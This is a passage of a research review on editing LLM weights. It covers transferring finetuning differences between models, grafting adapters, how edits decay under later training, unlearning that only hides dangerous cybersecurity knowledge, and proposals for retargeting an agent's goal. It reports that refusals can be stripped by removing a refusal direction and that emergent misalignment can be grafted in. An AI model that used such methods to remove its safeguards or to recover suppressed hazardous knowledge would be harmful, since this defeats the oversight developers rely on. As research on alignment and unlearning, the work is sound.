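How much finetuning complicates an edit seems to depend on whether the thing being edited was already in the model before finetuning. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared untuned and instruction-tuned versions of the same models, mainly Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

To locate factual knowledge, one study gave a model a false statement and replaced its activations, one position at a time, with those from a matching true statement. Positions where this moved the model's answer toward "true" presumably carry the relevant knowledge. On seven datasets, maps of this effect for untuned and instruction-tuned Llama correlated at 0.98 or more. A steering direction for truthfulness taken from the untuned model also changed the tuned model's true-or-false answers about as well as the tuned model's own direction did.

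Refusal was different, because the untuned model's refusal direction had little effect on the tuned model. The instruction-tuned Llama model refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction from the activations cut this to 1%, but removing the untuned model's direction left it at 95%. The tuned model refused 100% of harmless requests when its own direction was added, and 8% when the untuned model's was added.

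Du and colleagues suggest that developers could work out factual edits on an untuned model and carry them over to the tuned one. They didn't test this, and all their interventions changed activations rather than weights. Finding a fact in the same place in both models also doesn't guarantee that an edit there will work, since Hase and colleagues had found that tracing where a fact is stored does little to show where to edit it. A rule created by finetuning is more like refusal than like a fact learned before finetuning, so an editor would probably have to look for it in the finetuned model or in the difference between the two models' weights.

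### Moving a weight difference to another model

Finetuning may change a model's weights only slightly. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *Shadow-FT* that the untuned and instruction-tuned weights of Llama 3.1 8B differ by less than 2% on average. Experiments are needed to tell whether a weight difference still works after the model it is added to has changed in this way, and the largest tests transfer instruction tuning from one untuned model to another.

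Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamΔ for Direct Weight Mixing*, took the difference between the tuned and untuned versions of Llama 3 and added it to the untuned version of its successor, Llama 3.1:

θ_new = θ′_untuned + (θ_tuned − θ_untuned)

The models must have the same architecture and tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. Without any training, the combined 70-billion-parameter model reached about 95% of the performance of Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct. Its score for following instructions rose from 66.2% to 83.9%, and its score on API-Bank, a test of using software tools, rose from 13.3% to 82.9%.

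The combined model scored 49.8% on the mathematics test MATH, almost the same as Llama 3 Instruct (50.0%), which supplied the weight difference, and well below Llama 3.1 Instruct (66.2%). In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in both directions with the 8-billion-parameter models.

| Model | MATH | Following instructions |
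|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.0, untuned | 17.3% | 34.5% |
| Llama 3.0, untuned + 3.1 difference | 44.7% | 76.6% |
| Llama 3.0 Instruct | 28.8% | 76.6% |
| Llama 3.1, untuned | 19.3% | 36.4% |
| Llama 3.1, untuned + 3.0 difference | 29.9% | 83.3% |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 50.3% | 80.5% |

The mathematics score depends on which model supplied the weight difference, not on which model received it. This is good evidence that the difference carries what finetuning taught, rather than just activating something already in the receiving model. It doesn't show that a difference can displace a competing rule, because the receiving models had no instruction tuning to displace.

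Weight changes from finetuning can fail to transfer even between models with the same architecture. Lin and colleagues took five snapshots from the pretraining of one model, OLMo 2 7B, finetuned each on the same mathematics data, and added the resulting weight changes to the other snapshots. The last snapshot scored 65.5% on GSM8K before any change. Adding the weight changes from the snapshot just before it raised this to 77.1%, slightly above the 75.5% from finetuning the last snapshot itself. Adding those from the earliest snapshot lowered it to 19.6%. They conclude that transfer works best when no loss barrier separates the two starting models.

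An edit learned on an untuned model may need a different strength when it is added to a finetuned version of the same model. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained adapters on the untuned Qwen3-14B and added them to the instruction-tuned version, which they call grafting. They trained one adapter on bad medical advice of the kind that causes emergent misalignment. Training the instruction-tuned model directly on this advice made 15.0% of its answers to unrelated questions misaligned. With the grafted adapter, 0.13% were misaligned at normal strength and 15.8% at triple strength, and the model remained coherent. Someone who tested only the normal strength would have concluded that the behaviour didn't transfer.

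Grafts made from documents instead of conversations worked at normal strength, so the distance from the starting point matters more for some kinds of finetuning than for others. Increasing a vector's strength also makes it more likely to interfere with other vectors.

### Protecting trained habits

If a change transfers from the untuned model to the tuned one, an editor can learn it on the untuned model without disturbing what the tuned model learned in training. *GIFT* (Ruan, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with finetuning the tuned model directly, using the same 2,000 mathematics examples. Direct finetuning lowered the average score on five mathematics tests from 16.8% to 8.9% for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and from 41.3% to 21.2% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Training an adapter on the untuned model and adding it to the tuned one gave 18.0% for Llama and 38.0% for Qwen.

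Their own method also uses the tuned model during training, weighting each token of a training answer by the probability that the tuned model gives it. The adapter therefore learns mostly from high-probability tokens. This raised the scores to 22.0% and 42.9%. The method would be less suitable for replacing a rule, because a tuned model that follows the old rule would give low probabilities to the answers that the new rule requires.

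Nutter and colleagues measured a wider range of damage. In one experiment, they used invented documents to teach Qwen3-14B five false claims. Direct training produced stronger belief in the claims than grafting did, so the table includes an earlier snapshot of the directly trained model to compare the two methods at a similar strength of belief. "Preferences" measures how decisively the model prefers one option to another across many pairs.

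| Model | Belief in false claims | General ability | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned, unchanged | 9.8 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Direct training, complete | 92.8 | 63.6 | 30.6 |
| Direct training, matched belief | 84.2 | 66.3 | 33.1 |
| Graft | 81.8 | 78.1 | 60.1 |

When grafting and direct training produced about the same level of belief, grafting reduced general ability by less than one point and direct training by more than twelve. Direct training also made the model worse at distinguishing fact from fiction. In a related experiment, which trained odd traits into Qwen3-14B, the directly trained model assigned a 53% probability to Tyrell Corporation, a company from the film *Blade Runner*, being real. The grafted model assigned 18% and the unchanged model 3%.

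An experiment with OLMo-3-32B supports the idea that the stage of training matters. Nutter and colleagues trained adapters for the same trait, a concern for animal welfare, before instruction tuning and at several stages of it, then added each adapter to every released stage of the model. The adapter trained before instruction tuning preserved preferences at every stage, while all the later ones damaged them. This may be partly because the early adapter had a weaker effect. When it was added to the final instruct model, the model scored 42.4 out of 100 for expressing the trait, compared with 57.0 for direct training.

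A graft counts as a weight edit of the tuned model because that model is not itself trained. A graft can only contain what the untuned model can learn. Nutter and colleagues therefore expect grafts to work poorly when training requires the behaviour to be present already, as when developers train a model out of cheating on tests. Removing a rule learned in finetuning also has this requirement. A graft might add a competing rule, but the untuned model has no copy of the old rule for training to remove.

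### The comparison that would answer the question

To separate these effects, researchers would have to start from one untuned model, one finetuning dataset in which two cues agree, and one target rule. They would then build four versions.

| Version | Steps |
|---|---|
| Edit only | Edit the untuned model |
| Tune, then edit | Finetune it, then edit |
| Edit, then tune | Edit it, then finetune |
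| Retrain | Finetune it, then train on examples of the target rule |

All four would be tested on the same inputs where the cues conflict, in both directions, and on the same unrelated abilities. An unedited finetuned model and one with a random edit of equal size would serve as controls. Retraining should use no more conflicting examples than were used to work out the edit. Stronger edits usually do more damage, so a fair comparison requires versions that follow the target rule equally well.

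The two-weight classifier for shape and colour shows why the order of editing and finetuning could matter. Adding the shape vector, (1.8, 0), once to the finetuned weights wasn't enough to override colour. Adding it before finetuning would give the same result if finetuning then made its original change, but finetuning would probably make a smaller one. The edit raises the untuned classifier's score on the training input (1, 1) from 0.4 to 2.2, where the gradient of the usual classification loss is only about a quarter as large. Editing first might therefore keep the classifier from learning the colour rule.

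No published study seems to make this comparison in full. Li and colleagues edited matched tuned and untuned models, but only to change facts. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) reports that finetuning usually weakened earlier factual edits. Nutter and colleagues come closest. They gave Qwen3-14B the animal-welfare trait at different points in its training, and did the instruction tuning themselves on 200,000 examples.

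| Model | Expression of the trait (out of 100) | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 29 | 82% |
| Trait, then instruction tuning | 46 | 92% |
| Instruction tuning, then trait | 66 | 3% |
| Instruction tuning, then graft | 72 | 65% |

Training the trait first gave a milder trait and no loss of mathematical ability, while training it last nearly eliminated that ability. The graft avoided most of that loss. However, the trait added to the model's behaviour without replacing an old rule, and the experiment did not include conflicting cues or retraining toward a different rule.

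A full version should also test each edit both by copying the weight changes computed on the untuned model into the finetuned one and by applying the same method afresh to the finetuned model. If only the fresh edit worked, the likely obstacle would be that finetuning had changed the weights the edit starts from. If both failed on the finetuned model but the edit worked on the untuned one, the rule learned in finetuning would itself be hard to replace.

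## Does the edited behaviour last, and is the old rule gone?

Developers often keep training a model after an edit, and many compress it before release. These steps can bring the old behaviour back even if the edited weights hardly change, so researchers have to check the weights and the behaviour separately. Even if an edit lasts, it may have hidden the old rule without removing it, so someone could revive it.

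Later training that contains even a few examples of the old behaviour can undo most of an edit's effect, and factual edits often fade during later training even without such examples. Researchers have rarely tried to revive an old rule after a weight edit, so it is less clear whether the rule is gone. The closest evidence comes from unlearning, where most methods seem to hide knowledge instead of removing it.

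### How much of the effect survives

Glass and colleagues tested edits meant to reduce refusals or shorten answers on five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The edits scale what a model writes along a steering direction. The researchers then trained the edited models further in two ordinary ways. Supervised finetuning used 262,144 general instructions with answers, and about 260 of the answers (about 0.1%) were refusals. In reinforcement learning, a separate reward model scored the edited model's own answers, giving low scores to harmful ones.

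To measure how much of an edit's effect remained, they used

P = (original − after training) / (original − edited)

where each term is a refusal rate or an average answer length. P is 1 if the whole effect remains and 0 if it has gone. For example, Llama-3.1-8B's answers averaged 169.8 tokens originally, 85.1 after the edit and 70.2 after supervised finetuning:

P = (169.8 − 70.2) / (169.8 − 85.1) = 99.6 / 84.7 ≈ 1.18

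The value is above 1 because the answers became even shorter during finetuning.

| Model | Refusals, supervised | Refusals, reinforcement | Brevity, supervised | Brevity, reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.38 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 1.00 | 1.18 | 1.09 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.56 | 1.01 | 1.22 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 1.13 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | −0.04 | 0.89 | −0.03 | 0.96 |
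| Average | 0.31 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 1.03 |

On average, supervised finetuning undid 69% of the edit's effect on refusals and reinforcement learning undid 2%. This doesn't show that reinforcement learning generally undoes less of an edit, because it used different data, fewer than half as many steps and a tenth of the learning rate. A model that almost never refuses also produces few refusals for the reward model to reward.

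P can misstate how much of an edit's effect lasts, because it includes changes that the later training causes by itself. Reinforcement learning shortened the answers of unedited models too, from 107.8 to 95.9 tokens on average. The edited models ended at 59.4 tokens, so the edit still shortened answers by 36.5 tokens, compared with 47.1 originally. That is 77% of the original effect, rather than the uncorrected 103%. The same correction slightly raises the figure for the refusal edit. After supervised finetuning, unedited models refused 94% of harmful requests and edited ones 61%, which leaves about 39% of the original gap. Glass and colleagues report no such comparison for brevity after supervised finetuning, so the finetuning data may explain part of Llama's 1.18.

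### Why the behaviour must have returned by another route

If finetuning had simply reversed the edit, the edited matrices would again write along the steering direction d as they did before. Glass and colleagues tested this with a recovery ratio:

ρ = (‖dᵀW_after‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖) / (‖dᵀW_original‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖)

Here ‖dᵀW‖ measures how strongly a matrix can write along d, so ρ is 1 if training restores the full strength. After supervised finetuning of the refusal edit, ρ averaged 0.010, and it stayed below 0.02 in all 20 runs. The training cancelled 0.09% of the weight change on average, and 0.79% at most.

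A small matrix shows how the two measures differ. Suppose W has rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), and d is (1, 0). An edit that removes d sets the first row to (0, 0). If later training changes that row to (−0.02, 0.04), it is 2% as long as the original row, so ρ is 0.02. But the original row responded most strongly to inputs like (2, 1), and for that input the new row gives 0. Training has changed the weights along d without undoing any of the edit. In the real models, training also changed the weights along d, about three times as much as along random directions, but the new pattern had little in common with the old one.

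In the three Llama models, the edit had removed d from every matrix that writes to the residual stream. These matrices could write almost nothing along d, whatever input they received, so the restored refusals must have depended on something else, such as other directions that later layers had learned to use. The argument is weaker for Qwen and SOLAR, because the edit only reduced what their matrices wrote along d, and changes in earlier layers could have strengthened what was left.

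Suppose a behaviour's score is 2r + 0s, where the signals r and s are both 1 on the relevant inputs. An edit that sets the first weight to 0 lowers the score from 2 to 0. If later training raises the second weight to 1.5, the score rises to 1.5 and most of the behaviour returns, though the first weight is still 0. Someone who inspected only the first weight would conclude that the edit was intact.

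The two-weight classifier for shape and colour helps explain how so few refusals could have such a large effect. A rank-one edit gave it the weights (2.15, 0.35), so it follows shape. Further training on inputs where the cues agree raises both weights equally, and the classifier still follows shape. Only examples where the cues conflict can change the rule. If the input (1, −1) comes with the label B, as the colour rule requires, the edited classifier gives the wrong answer a probability of 86%. For an example where the cues agree, such as (1, 1), that probability is 8%. Each example changes the weights in proportion to this probability, so the conflicting example changes them about 11 times as much.

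Glass and colleagues did not trace which parts of the network took over. They also did not steer the retrained models along d again, which would have shown whether d still controlled refusals. They did not test LoRA, compression or models above 14 billion parameters, or vary the share of refusals in the data. They had no comparison with models that had learned the same behaviours through training, so the results don't show whether edits are less durable than ordinary finetuning. All five models had broad instruction tuning, and the edits strengthened or weakened behaviours without replacing one rule with another.

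### Factual edits under later finetuning

Factual edits can decay even when the model is later finetuned on unrelated data. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) tested 254 combinations of models, editing methods and finetuning methods. The table shows what share of 100 factual edits worked before and after finetuning on commonsense questions. All three models had not yet been finetuned when they were edited.

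| Model | Editing method | Before finetuning | After LoRA | After full finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 99.1% | 88.8% | 98.0% |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99.3% | 84.7% | 98.5% |
| GPT2-XL | MEMIT | 80.0% | 58.4% | 81.2% |
| GPT2-XL | AlphaEdit | 97.2% | 67.8% | 18.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | MEMIT | 86.0% | 76.3% | 22.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | AlphaEdit | 93.3% | 58.0% | 21.8% |

Across all the edit counts on this set of questions, full finetuning reduced edit success by an average of 74% in Llama-2 and less than 5% in GPT-J. Cheng and colleagues suggest that GPT-J's edits survive better because its matrices are larger, but the difference in size seems too small to explain the gap. In GPT2-XL, the same full finetuning destroyed most of AlphaEdit's edits but left MEMIT's working.

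Cheng and colleagues think that finetuning can freely overwrite the directions AlphaEdit uses, because existing knowledge doesn't depend on them, so they don't affect the loss. This explanation is incomplete, because a training step changes a matrix only along the inputs that the matrix receives. If the finetuning data never used those directions, the edit would stay in the matrix. More likely, the new data do use them, or finetuning changes earlier layers so that the edited fact no longer produces the same key.

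The second possibility matters because a locate-then-edit method only ensures that W′k = v for a particular key k. If an earlier layer starts producing a different key, the edit may fail even though W′ hasn't changed. In one experiment on Llama-2, Cheng and colleagues trained only the layers that the edit had not touched, and edit success still fell from 96% to 72%. Training only the edited layers lowered it to 66%. They also say that training every layer does less damage than either, but this comparison is doubtful because it relies on a success rate of 98%, while their main results for Llama-2 give 48% to 66% after training every layer.

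The test also affects how durable an edit looks. After 10,000 MEMIT edits and LoRA finetuning, GPT-J's success fell by 30 percentage points when it had to write the new answer, but by only 5 points when the new answer just had to be more likely than the old one.

Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, compared how well GPT-2 XL retained edited facts and facts learned in pretraining. They removed any finetuning text that shared important words with the test questions. After the edits, the model still knew about 80% of the pretrained facts, and this share hardly changed across four kinds of finetuning. It generally retained the edited facts less well, even though it had initially given the edited answers probabilities above 99%.

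ROME's edits survived best when the later training used short factual statements like those in the edit, and worst when it used web text, film reviews or instructions. Wen and Zhang suspect that ROME ties a fact to one format. Pretraining teaches a fact in many wordings and probably spreads it over many layers.

They also found that edited facts lasted as well as pretrained ones when they trained only the layers after the 40th of GPT-2 XL's 48. This left the edited layer and all earlier layers unchanged, so the edit kept receiving the same key. That may be why freezing protected edits here but not in Llama-2, where Cheng and colleagues froze only the edited layers. However, a mostly frozen model has less capacity to learn anything new.

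### Edited image generators

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?*, report that edits to image generators generally do not survive finetuning. In one test, they edited Stable Diffusion 1.4 to draw more equal numbers of men and women in six professions, then finetuned it on cartoon images or on photographs of particular objects and pets. This edit lasted better than their general conclusion suggests.

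On their scale, 0.5 appears to mean equal numbers. The average over the six professions was 0.77 in the original model, 0.55 after the edit and 0.61 after full finetuning. By Glass and colleagues' measure, about three quarters of the edit's effect remained after full finetuning. The average change per profession was 0.115 for each of full finetuning, LoRA and DoRA (a variant of LoRA), and 0.057 for DreamBooth, which teaches a model a new subject from a few photographs.

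Some of these changes were improvements, such as the figure for hairdressers, which moved closer to 0.5 after DoRA finetuning, from 0.63 to 0.43. Chance could also explain much of the average change. If each figure comes from the 30 images per profession that He and colleagues describe, two samples from the same balanced model would typically differ by about 0.10. In their other tests, finetuning also weakened edits to the appearance of objects.

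### When an edit fades, what comes back?

When an edit is lost, the model often gives some other answer instead of the old one. A return to the old answer would show that the old fact had survived the edit. Wen and Zhang used ROME to make GPT-2 XL answer "Apple" instead of "Microsoft" to a prompt about who developed Windows Mobile 6.5, then finetuned it on web text.

| Stage | Most likely answers |
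|---|---|
| Original | Microsoft 25.8%, Nokia 20.1% |
| After the edit | Apple 99.2%, Nokia 0.4% |
| After 0.4 epochs of finetuning | Apple 29.7%, Intel 17.9% |
| After 2 epochs | Intel 24.7%, Nokia 14.7% |

Cheng and colleagues saw the same pattern in some of their examples. A model that had learned to answer "Philadelphia" instead of "Paris" ended up answering "London". In another case, though, the original answer returned.

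Wen and Zhang's results don't establish their conclusion that ROME is good at erasing the old fact, because the edit may still suppress "Microsoft" after it has stopped producing "Apple". Researchers could check by subtracting the original edit from the finetuned weights and seeing whether "Microsoft" comes back, which would mean the old fact was never erased.

### Unlearning that hides knowledge

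Unlearning is usually done by finetuning, not weight editing, but it raises the same question of whether knowledge has been removed or only suppressed. Shone and Dunlap examined neurons in public models that had undergone unlearning of dangerous cybersecurity knowledge. They concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the figures.

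In the usual test, a model chooses A, B, C or D, and some of the unlearned models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities the models gave to the text of each answer. For 14 of the 23 models, the right answer still ranked first on most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

They found that the methods hid the knowledge in two main ways. Some methods created something like a backdoor, in which cybersecurity text acts as a trigger that disrupts the model's computation. The methods that looked most successful on the usual test worked this way. Other methods seemed to let the model compute the answer in its middle layers, then suppress it near the output. They did this by making neurons that are active on all text fire 3 to 50 times as strongly, or more.

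Changing the models' internals gave stronger evidence that the knowledge remained. In several models, returning a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some suppressed answers rank first again. For two other methods, unlearning had shifted the activations on cybersecurity questions in one main direction. When the researchers removed that shift, the right answer ranked first on 72% to 84% of the questions, up from 32% to 47%. Such small changes could hardly have restored the knowledge if it had been gone. This resembles the wrapper finding, in which deleting a few neurons revealed an older ability.

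Ranking the right answer first among four is easier than writing it unaided, so these results don't show that the models still had all their former skill. The other 9 models may still have had the knowledge, because a trigger that disrupts a model's computation could lower its score on both tests.

Researchers from Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts reached a similar conclusion by changing only the questions and prompts. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model can appear to have forgotten something in standard tests but still reveal it when questioned differently. The researchers recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026).

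### Rounding the weights

Hidden knowledge can also return without further training or clever questions. Quantisation compresses a model by rounding each weight to the nearest of a limited set of values. Glass and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Zhang and colleagues showing that quantisation can restore unlearned knowledge. Glass's team suspects that it might weaken steering edits too, but didn't test this.

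Suppose quantisation rounds each weight in the two-weight classifier to the nearest 0.5. The edited weights (2.15, 0.35) become (2.0, 0.5), which still follow shape. Subtracting the finetuning 1.1 times gave (0.19, 0), which follows shape only weakly. Those weights round to (0, 0), which leaves the classifier without any rule.

The outcome is harder to predict when an edit changes many weights slightly. Suppose an edit adds 0.01 to each of 1,000 weights, and compression rounds weights to values 0.1 apart. About 900 weights will round to the same value as they would have without the edit. The other 100 or so will cross a rounding boundary and move by a full 0.1. The total change is still about 10, but it now comes from a tenth of the weights. Whether the edited behaviour lasts depends on which weights those are, so an editor has to test the compressed model itself.

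### What a test for removal would include

A test for removal has to check for the old rule in more than one way, first by varying the wording of the request. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) describes facts that a model had learned but never produced when the request took the form of a list. Replacing one internal state, which depended on the form of the request, raised accuracy from 0% to 96.3%. The reverse replacement lowered it from 99.7% to 2.3%. A wrong answer to one kind of question is therefore poor evidence that a fact is missing.

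Some recent tests of unlearning take this into account. *Cascade* (2026) tests each fact with the original question, a paraphrase, indirect questions, partial clues and explicit attempts to extract it. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) also reverses the question, for instance by asking which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. It counts a fact as forgotten only if none of the questions reveals it. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) adds related text or worked examples to the prompt to see whether they bring the knowledge back.

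For a learned rule, the equivalent is to vary everything about the conflicting inputs except the conflict itself. The tester should also record the probabilities of the old rule's answers, because a rule can still influence a network without determining its final answer.

Retraining is a harsher test of whether the old behaviour is gone. *Memory Self-Regeneration* (2025), which studies image generators, treats fast recovery of an erased concept as a sign that the unlearning is unreliable. But retraining on the erased material can also teach it afresh, so fast recovery alone doesn't show that the model had kept the concept. In 2024, Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by retraining unlearned models on some of the removed facts, then testing them on others that nobody could infer from the first group. Accuracy on those other facts returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. The retraining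 hadn't taught them, so the models must have kept them.

Researchers could adapt this design to a learned rule. In the experiment by Lubana and colleagues, the position of a pasted box showed which of ten classes a photograph belonged to. If an edit made such a classifier follow the object instead, a tester could retrain it on five of the classes with boxes in their old positions, then test whether box position again determines its answers for the other five. If the positions follow no guessable order, the retraining can't teach the classifier where the other five boxes belong, so a classifier that still follows those positions must have kept the old rule. A control network first trained without informative boxes should get the same retraining, to check that the positions can't be guessed.

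## What would success mean for steering models after training?

A weight edit can be useful even if the old rule remains. The owner of a chatbot that flatters people may be satisfied with less flattery, whatever is left in the weights. Someone who wants an agent to pursue a different goal needs a much more thorough edit, because a remnant of the old goal could still shape the agent's plans. The table separates four grades of success, and success at one doesn't imply success at the next.

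| Grade | What the edit does | What a developer could do with it | Closest result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowering a trait | Makes a behaviour rarer, whatever causes it | Correct a fault without new training data | Edits along steering directions in chat models |
| Undoing a finetune | Restores an earlier rule and keeps other new skills | Repair an open-weight model that finetuning has damaged | Safety vectors that restore refusals |
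| Replacing a rule | Installs a chosen rule wherever it disagrees with the old one | Adjust a deployed model's behaviour without run-time machinery | The classifier that treats snow as road, though no finetune had taught it the old rule |
| Redirecting what a network pursues | Puts existing skills to work for a new goal | Change an agent's aim without rebuilding its abilities | Partial changes of goal in small game-playing agents |

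(An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download.)

*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* (2026) explains why developers might want to edit traits instead of removing them through further training. Good feedback on a wide range of situations is expensive, and feedback on a narrow range can teach a model unintended behaviour. The paper uses the contrastive method that Perin and colleagues later included in their comparison.

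One of its experiments comes close to testing whether a weight edit can replace a learned rule. The model was trained on arithmetic problems in which the user always suggested the right answer, so it could answer correctly either by trusting the user or by doing the sum. In the evaluation, the user was always wrong. The weight edit countered the effect of this training better than activation steering did. The test would be stronger if it also included users who are right.

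Replacing a rule still differs from changing the goal a network pursues. In a navigation app, correcting one wrong turn changes the route at one junction, while entering a new destination changes every turn, including those nobody thought to check. *How model editing could help with the alignment problem* (2023) argues that editing facts is not an adequate way to align a model. The most ambitious proposal is to edit the network's goal.

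### Retargeting the search

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed finding a network's planning process and giving it a different goal. He calls this "retargeting the search", where "search" means a general problem-solving process that takes a goal as input and looks for actions that achieve it.

The proposal works only if the network has developed such a process, with the goal separate from the machinery that pursues it. Wentworth takes this premise from an older argument that training can produce networks that are themselves optimisers.

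It also needs the network to have an internal concept of something worth aiming at, such as human values, what the user intends, or corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). Here Wentworth relies on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different minds learning about the same world end up with much the same concepts. His standard example is a box of gas. Collisions quickly scramble the details of individual molecules, so any observer, human or not, can predict how the gas will behave only from a few quantities such as its energy, volume and number of particles.

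Finally, researchers need tools that can find both the concept and the search process. They would then rewire the process to use the concept as its goal.

A basic weakness of training is that a network can learn a goal its developers didn't intend, just as the toy classifier learned colour instead of shape. Researchers call this the inner alignment problem, and setting the goal directly would remove it. Developers would still have to choose a good goal, and Wentworth wouldn't trust the method with a superintelligence, since a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

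### Does the network have a separable goal?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubted the premise about search in the comments on Wentworth's post. He considers it a very specific claim about how intelligence works, supported by weak arguments. He also pointed out that a network limited to 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might consider ten plans, or a million, but most of the work would then be in generating them, so changing how the network chooses among them might achieve little.

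A search along a corridor shows the difficulty. Number the squares from 0 to 10, with the agent at 5 and its goal at 0. A standard method called A* search always examines the square with the lowest value of

f = steps taken so far + estimated steps to the goal

Suppose an editor moves the goal to 10. If the agent calculates its estimates from the goal, the first square to the right gets 1 + 4 = 5 and the first to the left gets 1 + 6 = 7. The search goes straight to the new goal and examines six squares, including the starting one. But training may have stored the estimates as a fixed table of distances to 0. Then the left square gets 5 and the right square gets 7, and an agent that can examine only six squares ends its search at the old goal, even though the edit changed the goal correctly.

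Wentworth replied that a planner can generate new estimates for each goal. In a maze, for example, it can estimate the distance to any target by ignoring the walls and measuring a straight line. He expects many such shortcuts to depend more on the environment than on the goal.

Another commenter gave the chess program Stockfish as a counterexample. Its search is general, but it relies on shortcuts for judging whether a move helps it win, and on tables of solved endgames. These would be useless if someone retargeted it to own as many pawns as possible. The commenter expected retargeted systems to lose out to specialised ones. Others replied that the most dangerous systems would be general ones, which have to cope with unfamiliar tasks, and that a retargeted system might be good enough without being the best.

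Wentworth also pointed to people, who can take on jobs as different as finding housing for 13 guests at two days' notice and moderating an online debate. Shah eventually accepted that one design could work, in which a planner calls itself on smaller problems and the editor changes only the outermost goal. He still expected real systems to depend more on habits tuned to their training.

Evidence from small agents favours Shah so far. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* (2025) studied a 5-million-parameter transformer that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. Linear probes on the agent's activations predicted its next achievement, or the next item it would gather or make, no better than probes given only the game state. Steering along the probes' directions didn't make the agent pursue other goals either.

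Changing the weights worked better. The researcher finetuned copies of the agent for 50 million steps, each rewarded for a single goal, such as killing cows, making torches or placing stone on water. Copying only the 500 to 50,000 most-changed weights, out of 5 million, into the original agent made it score as well as the finetuned copy. Copying the weights for two goals usually made it pursue both. Repeated finetuning runs on the same reward also changed many of the same weights, so the selection was not arbitrary.

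This amounts to adding a very sparse task vector, and each new goal required its own finetuned copy. The study interprets the results as changes in the strength of goal-specific reflexes, with no sign of a planner that would accept any goal. The scores measure only the new reward, so they don't show whether the agent gave up its old aims. The study suggests that a language-model agent might be easier to redirect because its pretraining text may have taught it about almost any goal an editor could want.

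### Finding the target and every copy of the old goal

Even a network with a separable goal may lack the goal its developers want. *Looking for goal representations in an RL agent update post* (2024) points out that anyone editing an agent's goal has to know what the agent should pursue and how the agent encodes it. That goal also has to be easy to express in the agent's concepts.

*The Plan* (2025), Wentworth's yearly account of his research, still aims at retargeting the search and treats natural abstraction as the main bottleneck. A commenter on it objected that love and humour may be natural concepts for humans but not for an AI. These concepts may depend on the kind of mind that has them, unlike the scrambling of gas molecules, which is the same for any observer. The commenter also argued that even an exact copy of today's human values might not be enough, because the way people revise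 their values as they learn also depends on how human minds work.

In his original post, Wentworth expected "user intention" to be easier to find in a network than "human values". He thought editors would probably have to combine several of the network's concepts to specify the target, which would require learning how those concepts fit together. By the end of 2025, he was still looking for the next step in the theory that would make such edits possible.

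An edit may also miss copies of the old goal. In the maze-solving network, changing the channels that tracked the cheese redirected the mouse only some of the time. In the corridor, the table of distances is a copy of the old goal, though it doesn't look like one. Later training could also rebuild a goal in a different way, as happened with refusals in the models that Glass and colleagues edited.

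Wentworth suggests addressing this by retargeting regularly during training, while the search process is still forming and has less time to grow around the wrong goal. One commenter suggested using the same tools only to read the goal, then restarting training with different settings if it is wrong. This would take more compute than editing, but it would avoid having to find and rewrite every copy of the goal.

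### How weight edits compare with other methods

Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, compared prompting, finetuning, adapters and steering on eight criteria. They rate steering vectors made from average differences in activations as reliable, specific, efficient and easy to reverse, but report mixed evidence on whether the effects generalise. Their comparison doesn't include weight edits, so the table here adds a row for them based on the weight-editing experiments.

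| Method | Data | Cost | Reversal | Side effects | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight edit | A few contrasting texts, or models finetuned for the purpose | Often low; nothing extra per answer | Exact if someone keeps the edit | Reach every user; vary greatly by method | The change may be small enough to inspect, but behaviour needs testing |
| Retraining | Hundreds to many thousands of examples | Usually the highest; nothing extra per answer | Needs a saved copy or a removable adapter | Can erase older abilities | Mostly by testing behaviour |
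| Run-time steering | Contrasting texts | Low to set up; extra work on every answer | Switch it off | Grow with strength | Easy to compare answers with and without it |
| Prompting | None, or a few examples | Almost none to set up; longer inputs | Delete the text | Depend on wording | Anyone can read the instruction, but its effects need testing |

An edited model runs like any other, which is the main practical advantage over run-time steering. Sun and colleagues note that weight edits preserve the standard computation and work with software that processes many requests in parallel. But everyone who uses those weights gets the edit, whereas an operator can steer or prompt the model differently for each user.

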